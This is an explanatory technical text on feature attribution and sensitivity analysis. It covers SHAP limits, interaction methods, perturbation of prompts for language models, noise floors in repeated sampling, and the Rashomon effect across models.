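Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on what can be learned from feature weights when the method that produces them is complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the output for the case minus the average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's weight depends only on that feature's function. SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

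Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the network's score. The user may apply any rule to the weight of income, such as "a positive weight means that the score rises". Bilodeau and colleagues define the rule's sensitivity and specificity as its worst-case chances of recognising each of the two kinds of network. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

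A coin flip already reaches this limit by scoring 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the weight is guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood of the case. It also requires that the networks can represent simple functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do.

A model with one feature, income, shows why. Completeness forces the weight to equal the score minus the average score over the baseline. If an applicant scores 0.6 and the average is also 0.6, income gets a weight of zero. The score could be flat around the applicant's income, or rise or fall steeply there, because its values at other incomes can bring the average to 0.6 in each case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from near-zero Shapley values that eligibility criteria for a clinical trial had no effect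 on patients' measured survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe in general.

Experiments also tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. Ten networks were trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then checked to see whether the weights predicted how the output changed when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Derivatives and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The tests covered only small changes, which SHAP values were not designed to measure, but they show that it is a mistake to read SHAP values as predictions about such changes.

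The theorem doesn't directly cover single removal, because single removal isn't complete, as the sum of 2 shows. But it has a similar limitation. If a network has only one feature, the signed change from removing it is a complete weight, with the replacement value as the baseline. A weight of zero then means the output is the same at the actual and replacement values, though it could still rise and fall between them. Single removal reliably shows whether one particular replacement changes one particular output, and testing other values requires more runs.

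### Interactions in language models

These problems are more common in language models because words depend heavily on each other and text is often repetitive. Naudot and colleagues compared single removal with Shapley values on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. They treated each symptom as a feature and measured how much the answer's meaning changed when symptoms were missing. Agreement between the two methods fluctuated noticeably as the number of symptoms increased from four to ten. Because the study used Shapley values as the standard, this shows that the methods differ but doesn't establish that single removal is wrong.

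They also tested a compromise, which calculates Shapley values within a small sliding window of neighbouring features and keeps everything outside the window in the prompt. With ten symptoms and a window of three, this takes at most 64 runs instead of 1,024. It agreed with full Shapley values more consistently than single removal did. However, it never removes two features together if they are too far apart to share a window. If the first and last symptoms in a long list are redundant, both still score zero.

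Other researchers look for the interactions themselves. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one weight mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from the combination. Their algorithm represents the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words:

$$f(m)=\sum_k(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

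Here $m$ records which words are present, $k$ is a set of words, and $F(k)$ is the coefficient for that set. The coefficient is added if an even number of the set's words are present and subtracted if the number is odd. In the two-sentence example, the coefficient for the pair is −1/4 if either sentence is enough and 1/4 if both are necessary, so its sign distinguishes the two cases.

A text of a thousand words has $2^{1000}$ such terms, but Kang and colleagues rely on almost all of them being close to zero. They use an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to mask in each run and to work out which few terms are large. With their settings and a base-2 logarithm, their formula gives roughly 38,000 runs for a thousand features, compared with 1,001 for removing one feature at a time. Earlier methods for finding interactions could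 handle only about 20 features.

On movie reviews and two sets of reading questions, the resulting formula predicted the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods with one weight per feature. In one text of 128 sentences, the most important group of three matched the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. The tests used to measure this accuracy masked words or sentences at random, removing half of them on average. The formula may be less accurate when little of the text is masked, which is usually the relevant case for a reader asking about one word.

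Kang and colleagues also examined a puzzle about a runaway trolley heading away from the people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative weights to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using the new method, they found that both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" acted as a group to push the model towards the wrong answer. This fits their suggestion that the model has overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

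The method fails if a model's output depends on many terms at once. However, *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, reports that about 200 terms often predicted outputs about as well as a much larger set did. This held for both reviews of 256 to 512 words and image captions, though 200 terms are still a lot for a person to read.

Interactions can also be unstable. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured them in 50 open language models, using several versions of each prompt that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Their measure extends the formula for pairs to sets of any size by adding and subtracting the outputs for all subsets. When reformatting changed a model's answer, about half of the strong interactions switched sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions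 switched sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half.

The largest sets of words were the least stable, which Qin and colleagues interpret as a sign that models represent complex patterns unreliably. Part of the instability may come from the arithmetic, because the interaction of ten words combines 1,024 outputs. If a new format shifts each output by an independent random amount, the interaction typically shifts 32 times as much as a single output, compared with twice as much for a pair of words. Kang and colleagues chose a different formula partly because this formula amplifies noise. An explanation should therefore rely on an interaction found in a prompt only if the interaction remains important when the format changes.

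## Language models: words as features and answers that vary

Sensitivity weights are harder to calculate for a language model than for a network with numeric inputs. An analyst can set a garden's size to zero, but a word such as "severe" has no zero value. Language models also usually sample their words at random from the output distribution, so the answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. The analyst therefore has to decide how to alter the text, and then separate the effect of that change from the ordinary variation between runs.

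### Tokens, fields and sentences

Language models read text as tokens, but a single token is often too small to be a sensible feature. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to make predictions from rows of data written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". The two tasks were predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, from 14 fields, and predicting heart disease, from 13. Deleting only the token "5" could turn an age of 50 into 0, so the model would respond to a false age instead of a missing one. The method therefore deletes the whole field, both name and value, and leaves the surrounding instructions unchanged.

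This keeps the prompt readable, but it isn't neutral, because the model learned from rows that list every field and a row with gaps is unfamiliar. Chaudhary and colleagues approximate Shapley values by running the model on up to 800 subsets of the fields for each person, and a random subset leaves out about half the fields. They then subtract the lowest score from all the scores and scale the results to sum to one. The lowest-ranked field therefore always gets a weight of zero, even if removing it changes the prediction.

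Splitting a word can also lower its weight. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) scored the tokens of a prompt whose two parts were labelled "Passage" and "Question". In the models they used, "Question" was a single token and scored high, while the two tokens that made up "Passage" scored lower. One likely reason is that each half of a word is easy to guess from the other, so hiding one half removes little information.

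Testing a long text sentence by sentence takes fewer model runs than testing it word by word, but gives less detail. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called MExGen, which scores every sentence, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. For a text with 40 sentences of 20 words each, deleting one word at a time takes 801 runs, including the run on the full text. Deleting one sentence at a time takes 41, and testing every word in the top three sentences adds 60, for a total of 101. However, redundant sentences can both score near zero, in which case MExGen doesn't score the words in them.

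MExGen can score parts of a text by single removal or by either of two more elaborate methods that remove several parts at once. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the three on eight combinations of model and dataset by deleting the top-ranked parts of each text and measuring how far the output moved. Single removal scored at most about 10% below the better of the other two. In seven of the eight combinations it beat PartitionSHAP, an established method based on Shapley values. The researchers also asked two language models to rank the parts of a text by importance to their own summaries. Single removal beat these rankings in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. The test favours methods that delete text, because it deletes text too.

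### How to take a word out

Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "The patient has severe chest pain" and the feature is the word "severe". The analyst can alter the word in several ways, and the weight's meaning depends on which one they choose.

| Method | Altered sentence | What the weight measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | The patient has chest pain | The effect of including the word |
| Masking | The patient has ___ chest pain | The effect of the word when the model can see that something is missing |
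| Substituting a synonym | The patient has intense chest pain | The effect of the wording |
| Substituting a contrasting word | The patient has mild chest pain | The effect of the stated fact |
| Averaging | "severe", "mild", "sudden" and every other token, weighted by how well each fits | The information the word adds to its context |

Deleting a word is simple, but it can leave a sentence that is broken or has a new meaning. Deleting "not" from "The defendant is not guilty" reverses the claim instead of removing it. Masking avoids this by putting a blank in the word's place. It suits models that learned to fill in blanks during training, but most chat models didn't, so the blank itself may affect their answers.

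Substitution keeps the sentence natural, but the weight depends heavily on the replacement word. A model that handles synonyms perfectly would give the same advice for "severe" and "intense" pain, so the weight would be near zero even if severity determined the advice. A low weight from synonyms therefore shows that the model's output is stable under rewording, not that the word has no influence on it.

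Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a substitute by averaging over every token in the model's vocabulary. They keep the model's original answer $r$ fixed and compare its probability with and without knowledge of the token at position $j$:

$$A_j=\ln\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_{w}P(w\mid c)\,P(r\mid p_{j=w})}$$

$p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the rest of the prompt on both sides of the gap, and $p_{j=w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in the gap. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so it can't give $P(w\mid c)$ directly. We can compute it with Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each $w$ given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens given $w$ and the earlier tokens, then scaling the results to sum to one.

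Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", the answer is "Paris", and only three words can fill the place of "France": "France" itself with a probability of 0.5, "Italy" with 0.3 and "Spain" with 0.2. The model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.9 for "France" and 0.01 for each of the other two. The weighted average probability of "Paris" is 0.455, so the score of "France" is ln(0.9 / 0.455) = 0.68. If an earlier sentence had made "France" 99% certain, the score would be only 0.01, although changing the word to "Italy" would still change the answer. In numerical data, replacement values that fit the other features lower weights in the same way.

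A negative score means that the original answer would be more likely, on average, without that token. In one prompt, the token "age", the second half of the label "Passage", had a negative score for a small Llama model. The model preferred the token "entence", which looks like a fragment of "Sentence". When the researchers replaced the whole label with "Sentence", the model's answer became more coherent. Replacing only "age", which turned the label into "Passentence", gave the same improved answer.

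The method requires the model's log-probabilities and a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a prompt of 200 tokens has about 30 million single-token variants. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most likely tokens in future. They tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts and report that their scores were usually better than, or close to, those of five other methods, but seven prompts are too few to show which method is best.

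### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A setting called temperature controls how much a language model's answers vary. The software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. With logits of 2 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and two runs of the same prompt give different answers 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.4, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007, and two runs differ about 1% of the time. If the analyst runs each prompt only once at a temperature of 1, a feature with no effect has a 21% chance of seeming to change the decision.

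As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but its output can still vary between runs. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and Shilpika and colleagues explain that the resulting rounding errors slightly shift the log-probabilities. They used stricter, slower settings to prevent this.

When the model's probabilities are available, the analyst can compare them instead of randomly sampled answers. Chaudhary and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer's first token, add together variants such as "Yes" and "yes", and compare the results using Jensen-Shannon divergence. For longer answers, Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep the original answer fixed and calculate the average log-probability of its tokens with and without each part of the input text.

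When a model returns only text, the analyst has to compare the text of the answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five ways of scoring how similar a new answer is to the original. On news summaries, the rankings from these five scores correlated much more strongly with each other (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95) than with the ranking from the model's own log-probabilities (0.43 to 0.58).

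In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought one of the text scores explained the summaries more faithfully, and 35% chose the log-probabilities. The survey measures how convincing the explanations looked, since participants couldn't observe what determined the model's output. Text scores can also penalise harmless changes. In the researchers' example, "She was born in Houston" scores only 0.4 out of 1 against the original answer, "She was born and raised in Houston", although it answers the question equally well.

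### Comparing whole sets of answers

Another approach is to run each prompt many times and compare the two sets of answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose such a method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). It requires only the ability to run the model repeatedly and a tool for comparing texts. One intended use is to check whether a model's legal advice depends on an irrelevant detail, such as a person's name. The procedure works as follows:

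1. Split the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks.
2. For each word, find $k$ close substitutes. In theory these are its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where each word is a list of numbers and words with similar meanings lie close together. In practice, the researchers asked GPT-4 for synonyms.
3. Run the original prompt $n$ times and each altered prompt $m$ times. The published code uses 40 runs of each, and the experiments used a temperature of 1.
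4. Convert every answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
5. Calculate the energy distance between the original answers and the altered ones.
6. Calculate a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if the substitution had no effect.
7. Average the distances and p-values over the substitutes, and over all the places where the word occurs.

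The energy distance compares the gaps between the two sets of answers with the gaps inside each set:

$$E=2\,\overline{d(x,y)}-\overline{d(x,x')}-\overline{d(y,y')}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers to the original prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are answers to the altered one, and each bar is an average over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. The function $d$ must be a distance. The main text of the paper uses a similarity, which reverses the sign, so the most influential word would get the lowest score. The code in the appendix uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and gives the correct sign.

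Suppose two runs of the original prompt give "Rest at home" and "Stay in and rest", and two runs of the altered prompt give "Rest at home" and "See a doctor". The distance between "Rest at home" and "Stay in and rest" is 0.1, and the distance between either of them and "See a doctor" is 0.6.

| Pairs | Distances | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original with altered | 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.325 |
| Original with original | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.05 |
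| Altered with altered | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.30 |

The energy distance is 2 × 0.325 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.30. With similarities of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in place of the distances, the same formula gives −0.30.

To get the p-value, the software pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, 500 times by default. The p-value is the share of these splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. The four answers above can form two pairs in only three ways, which give distances of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. None is smaller than the real distance of 0.30, so the p-value is 1 and there is no evidence that the substitution had an effect. If both answers to the altered prompt had been "See a doctor", the real distance would have been 1.15, against 0.05 for the other two splits, and the p-value would have been 1/3. That is the lowest p-value possible with two runs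 of each prompt. Getting below 0.05 takes at least four runs of each.

The energy distance also has a noise floor, the score that appears when nothing has changed. If two independent answers to the same prompt are on average a distance $D$ apart, comparing $n$ answers with $m$ further answers to that prompt gives an expected score of

$$D\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

When $D$ is 0.2, the floor is 0.2 with two runs of each prompt and 0.01 with forty. A word that scores 0.01 may therefore have no effect.

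### Weak points in the procedure

Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in output divided by the size of the change in the word, but their algorithm leaves out the division. A word with no close synonym can therefore get a higher weight than a word with many, simply because its substitute differs more in meaning from the original.

They chose energy distance partly because it can detect more than a shift in the average answer. With cosine distance, however, it loses most of this advantage. If we scale every embedding to a length of one, the formula simplifies to

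$$E=\lVert\bar u-\bar v\rVert^2$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the average embeddings of the original and altered answers. Two sets of answers with the same average embedding get a score of zero, however differently the individual answers are spread. Suppose a substitution doubles the average distance between answers from 0.1 to 0.2 but leaves the direction of the average embedding unchanged. The score would rise by only 0.003. With ordinary straight-line distance (L2), the energy distance between the full distributions is zero only if they are identical.

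Averaging the p-values can also hide a substitution that clearly changed the answers. If three synonyms give p-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.37. In an example about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant average p-value, and Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable. But the effects could also have been too small to detect with that number of runs, or averaging could have hidden them.

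The researchers tested how much the results depend on their choices:

- They replaced cosine distance with L1 and L2 distances between embeddings, and found that all three ranked the words similarly.
- They compared energy distance with earth mover's distance and with a simple difference in averages. They report that the measures consistently ranked the same words as important.
- They varied the number of runs for three prompts and tracked the rank correlation between the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It fluctuated with few runs and settled down with more.

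The paper presents these comparisons mainly in graphs and lists only four main prompts. The agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. For embeddings with a length of one, the L2 distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance, so both rank any set of answer pairs the same way. All the measures also use the same substitutes, answers and embeddings. If GPT-4 suggested a poor synonym, or the embeddings missed an important difference between two answers, the mistake would affect every measure.

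The tests show that the choice of distance made little difference on these prompts, but not that the weights are correct or that the measures would agree on other tasks. A stronger test would use prompts in which a word's correct weight is known. For example, an irrelevant word added to a question should score no higher than the noise floor. The test of sample size is also limited, because a stable correlation between two models doesn't prove that either model's weights are stable. Repeating the whole procedure on one model would measure that stability directly.

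### The cost of testing every word

For a prompt of 200 words, with $k$ substitutes for each word and $m$ runs of every version, the number of model calls is

$$m(200k+1)$$

With three substitutes and 40 runs, this comes to 24,040 calls. The algorithm as written also reruns the original prompt for every substitute, which raises the total to 48,000, but an analyst can reuse one set of original answers. Deleting each of ten sentences in turn would take 440 calls.

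Testing many words also produces false alarms. If none of the 200 words has any effect and the analyst tests each one at the 0.05 significance level, about ten will seem to matter by chance. If all the tests reuse the same original answers, the false alarms can also cluster, because an unusual set of original answers makes many words look influential at once.

The published algorithm doesn't correct for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00025. With 500 random splits, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, so the analyst would need at least 4,000 splits to measure one that small. A less strict alternative limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported words. The analyst can also use the first round of tests only to pick a few candidate words, then retest those with fresh answers.

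### A noise floor for moral judgments

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) shows how much a noise floor can affect a study's conclusions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all at a temperature of 0.4, to choose one of five verdicts, such as blaming the narrator, the other person, both or neither.

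Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, for about 129,000 judgments in total:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Two point-of-view edits retold the story in the first person without the forum's usual language, or in the third person.
- Six persuasion edits added or replaced a remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing."

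The researchers ran each original dilemma three times per model and used the most common verdict as the baseline. They counted a flip when an edit produced a different verdict from the baseline. Across all models, verdicts flipped after 7.5% of surface edits, 10.8% of persuasion edits and 24.3% of point-of-view edits. The noise floor from rerunning the prompt was 8.3%, so the researchers conclude that surface edits had little additional effect.

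However, this floor is the share of dilemmas where the three original runs did not all agree, which isn't the same as a flip. Suppose a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. Three runs will disagree 14% of the time, but a further run will differ from their most common verdict only 6% of the time. If the model gives only two different verdicts in each dilemma, the flip rate from rerunning alone is between one third and two thirds of the published floor. The last column of the table gives this estimate.

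| Model | Surface edits | Point-of-view edits | Published floor | Estimated flips from rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

Surface edits show no effect on average when compared with the published floor, although the flip rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude both exceed their own floors. Compared with the estimate, rerunning alone could explain DeepSeek's flips, but surface edits probably have a small effect on the other three models. An analyst could settle this by running each original dilemma a fourth time and counting flips the same way as for an edit.

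Some answers that flip after a surface edit may also be reasonable responses to lost information. One edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dilemma about body image. Two reviewers checked 100 altered dilemmas and judged that all preserved the central conflict, but 6% failed at least one of their other checks.

The effect of changing the point of view is far above either version of the floor. But retelling a story changes many words at once, and the researchers also adapted their instructions to each format, so the 24.3% can't be attributed to the narrator's perspective alone.

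An average floor can also mislead about an individual dilemma. The more a model's verdict on a dilemma varied between identical runs, the more often edits flipped it, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped after 54.0% of edits, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. A flip is therefore much stronger evidence of an effect in a dilemma where the model always gives the same verdict than in one where its verdict varies.

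The instructions around a text can affect a model's answer as much as the text does. On 100 unaltered dilemmas, moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which sets the model's general behaviour, changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Removing the instructions and letting the models reply freely changed 55%, but part of that figure may come from sorting the free replies into the five verdicts, which two human annotators did the same way only 66% of the time.

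## How the weights differ between models

Two models can predict equally well and still have very different sensitivity weights. The simplest cause is redundant features. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, from a tax return and from payslips, and the two figures always match. One credit model uses the tax figure as its score, a second uses the payslip figure, and a third uses their average. All three give every applicant the same score. But if we change one figure at a time by one unit and hold the other fixed, the tax and payslip figures get weights of (1, 0) in the first model, (0, 1) in the second and (0.5, 0.5) in the third.

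The random starting values of the coefficients can determine which of these models the bank ends up with. Suppose it trains a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each coefficient to reduce the error. Because the two features are always equal, each step changes both coefficients by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If the coefficients should add up to 1 and they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at 0 and 0.2, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. If the training method also penalises the squares of the coefficients, both move towards 0.5, so a training setting can change the weights without changing any prediction on real data.

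### The range over all good models

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose measuring a feature's importance in every good model instead of just one:

1. Choose a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model.
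2. Keep every model in the class whose expected error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the reference model. These models form the Rashomon set.
3. For each one, swap the feature's values between cases and divide the resulting error by the normal error. This ratio is the model's reliance on the feature.
4. Report the smallest and largest reliance in the set.

A reliance of 1 means that swapping the values doesn't change the error, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the error. In the bank example, suppose the outcome is income plus random noise, with a variance of 1 for income and 0.5 for the noise. If a model multiplies the tax figure by $b$ and the payslip figure by $1-b$, its normal squared error is 0.5, and swapping the tax figures adds $2b^2$. Its reliance on the tax figure is therefore $1+4b^2$, or 5, 1 and 2 for the three models.

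The range can be much wider than that. A model that multiplies the tax figure by 3 and the payslip figure by −2 also leaves every applicant's score unchanged, but its reliance on the tax figure is 37. When two features are exact copies, the range has no upper limit unless the analyst restricts the coefficients. Fisher and colleagues show how to calculate the range for linear models with such a restriction.

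If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature, whereas a lower end of 1 means that at least one good model does not. Measuring how much a particular network uses the feature still requires perturbing that network's inputs.

Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They took a broad class of models that predict COMPAS scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score, though they could still play a smaller role. The conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

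In 2018, calculating the range for neural networks was an open problem, and it's still only partly solved. *VAR* (2025) reports that researchers can now list every near-optimal decision tree and additive model, but can only sample near-optimal neural networks. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes its approximation as the first for computer vision. It covers one type of network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples.

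Research on decision trees shows that a feature ranking from a single model can be misleading. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by how much worse the trees became without them, once using only the best tree and once using 10,000 good trees. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.22 on a bank dataset and 0.71 on a diabetes dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlations to 0.64 and 0.89. An analyst may therefore not need all the good models, though this result doesn't establish how many neural networks would be enough.

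The practical way to get a sample of neural networks is to train the same network several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting connection weights and the order of the training data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found deep networks with nearly identical performance that relied on different subsets of the input features. Networks with matching predictions didn't necessarily have matching explanations. The tests used both perturbation and derivative-based methods.

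Summaries of explanations can vary less between models than the individual explanations do. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that a network's map of important image regions can change with the random seed. But the correlations calculated from such maps remained highly stable when the networks were retrained, or reasonably stable in one version. The paper used a derivative-based method, so the result may not apply to perturbations.

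### When similar outputs guarantee similar weights

There is a simple condition under which two models must have similar weights. Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ the perturbed one, and suppose that models $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $e$ on each. Then

$$\big|[f(x)-f(x')]-[g(x)-g(x')]\big|\le |f(x)-g(x)|+|f(x')-g(x')|\le 2e$$

The two changes in output therefore differ by at most $2e$. Taking absolute values and averaging over cases can't widen this gap, so the global weights also differ by at most $2e$.

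Suppose two models predict house prices, and their predictions never differ by more than 5,000 euros, whether or not the garden is set to zero. One predicts 300,000 with the garden and 290,000 without it, so it gives the garden a weight of 10,000. The other predicts 305,000 and 285,000, which gives a weight of 20,000. The weights differ by 10,000, the most the limit allows. That difference would hardly matter for the size of the house, which had a weight of 96,700 in the original example, but it is larger than the garden's weight of 8,300 in that example.

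The condition must also hold at the perturbed input, and accuracy on real data can't establish that. The bank's three models give the same output as each other for every real applicant. If we change the tax figure from 1 to 0 and leave the payslip figure at 1, their outputs become 0, 1 and 0.5. No real applicant has two different figures, so testing on real applicants can't reveal this disagreement.

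Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general version for all $d$ features of a case at once. If $\phi(f)$ and $\phi(g)$ are the lists of signed weights for the two models, the distance between them satisfies

$$\lVert\phi(f)-\phi(g)\rVert_2\le 2\sqrt d\;e$$

For single removal, this follows from the first result. Each of the $d$ weights differs by at most $2e$, so the sum of the squared differences is at most $4de^2$, and its square root is at most $2\sqrt d\,e$. With 16 features and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 0.08. The same formula holds for Shapley values.

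The replacement values determine which inputs count towards $e$. If the values are fixed, or come from the data without regard to the other features, $e$ is the largest difference between the models on any possible input, including unrealistic ones. If the values are chosen to fit the other features, $e$ is the largest difference on realistic inputs only. Features that are exact copies of each other then always get a weight of zero, so the bank's three models have the same weights, which no longer show which figure each model uses.

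Lin and colleagues also cover the case where only some of the altered inputs are realistic. Suppose the models differ by at most $e$ on realistic inputs, a share $Q$ of the replacements gives realistic inputs, and no two outputs can be more than $M$ apart. After averaging over the replacements, the models' outputs differ by at most

$$Qe+(1-Q)M$$

For probabilities, $M$ is 1. If $e$ is 0.01 and nine in ten replacements are realistic, the limit is 0.109, 0.1 of which comes from the unrealistic replacements.

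These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they are often far too cautious. They are most useful when one model, such as a compressed copy of a large network, is meant to imitate another. If the copy's outputs closely match the original's on both normal and perturbed inputs, its weights will match too. Models with matching weights can still have different outputs. For example, a model that outputs $x$ and one that outputs $-x$ have the same sensitivity weight, although their outputs move in opposite directions.

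### Differences caused by confidence

Two models can also seem to weigh features differently just because one is more confident. Suppose two models each decide between "yes" and "no" using features $a$ and $b$. In the first model, $a$ adds 2 to the logit of "yes" and $b$ adds 1. In the second, $a$ adds 4 and $b$ adds 2. The logit of "no" is zero in both.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit weights of $a$ and $b$ | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
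| Probability of "yes" with both features | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Probability without $a$ | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Probability without $b$ | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Change from removing $a$ | 0.222 | 0.117 |
| Change from removing $b$ | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Ratio of the two changes | 3.1 | 7.5 |

Feature $a$ has twice the weight of $b$ in both models when the change in output is measured in logits. When it is measured in probabilities, $a$ has 3.1 times the weight of $b$ in the first model and 7.5 times in the second. The ratios differ because a change in logit has little effect on a probability close to 1. Removing $b$ from the second model leaves a logit of 4, where the probability is still 0.982. The second model is the first one run at a temperature of 0.5, so anyone who compared the probability weights could mistake a temperature setting for a difference in how much the models depend on each feature.

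Scaling the weights into percentages doesn't solve the problem, since $a$ gets 76% in the first model and 88% in the second. Comparing only the rankings helps in this example but can fail when some features raise the logit and others lower it. Suppose removing one feature lowers the logit from 1 to 0, and removing another raises it from 1 to 2.2. The first removal changes the probability more, by 0.23 against 0.17. If we halve all the logits, the second changes it slightly more, by 0.13 against 0.12.

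Comparing shares of the change in logit difference removes this effect when one model's logits are a multiple of the other's, as they are here, but real models rarely differ only by a constant factor. Probabilities are the right measure of how often a model's decisions would change in practice, because that depends on the model's confidence.

### Seven language models on one prompt

Comparisons between language models also have to account for answers that vary from run to run. Rauba and colleagues developed a method that compares repeated answers before and after a synonym replaces a word. They applied it to seven language models and calculated the rank correlation between the word weights of each pair of models. The correlations appear to come from the clinical prompt about a man with heart failure that they used to introduce the comparison.

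| | GPT-4 | Llama-3-8B | MagicPrompt | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | | | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| MagicPrompt | | | | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | | | | | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Phi-3-mini | | | | | | 0.05 |

The table doesn't support Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that models with similar architectures, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, agree more than others. The correlation between those two is 0.14, the median of the 21 pairs. GPT-3.5 agrees more with Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, than with GPT-4. The highest correlation, 0.44, is between Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt, a model made for writing prompts for an image generator. GPT-4 correlates more with GPT-3.5 than with any of the other five models, but one pair of related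 models isn't enough to test a claim about related models in general.

Most of the correlations are also too small to distinguish from chance. The clinical prompt has about 57 distinct words, numbers and punctuation marks. Two unrelated rankings of 57 items will usually have a correlation between −0.26 and 0.26. Only four of the 21 pairs fall outside that range.

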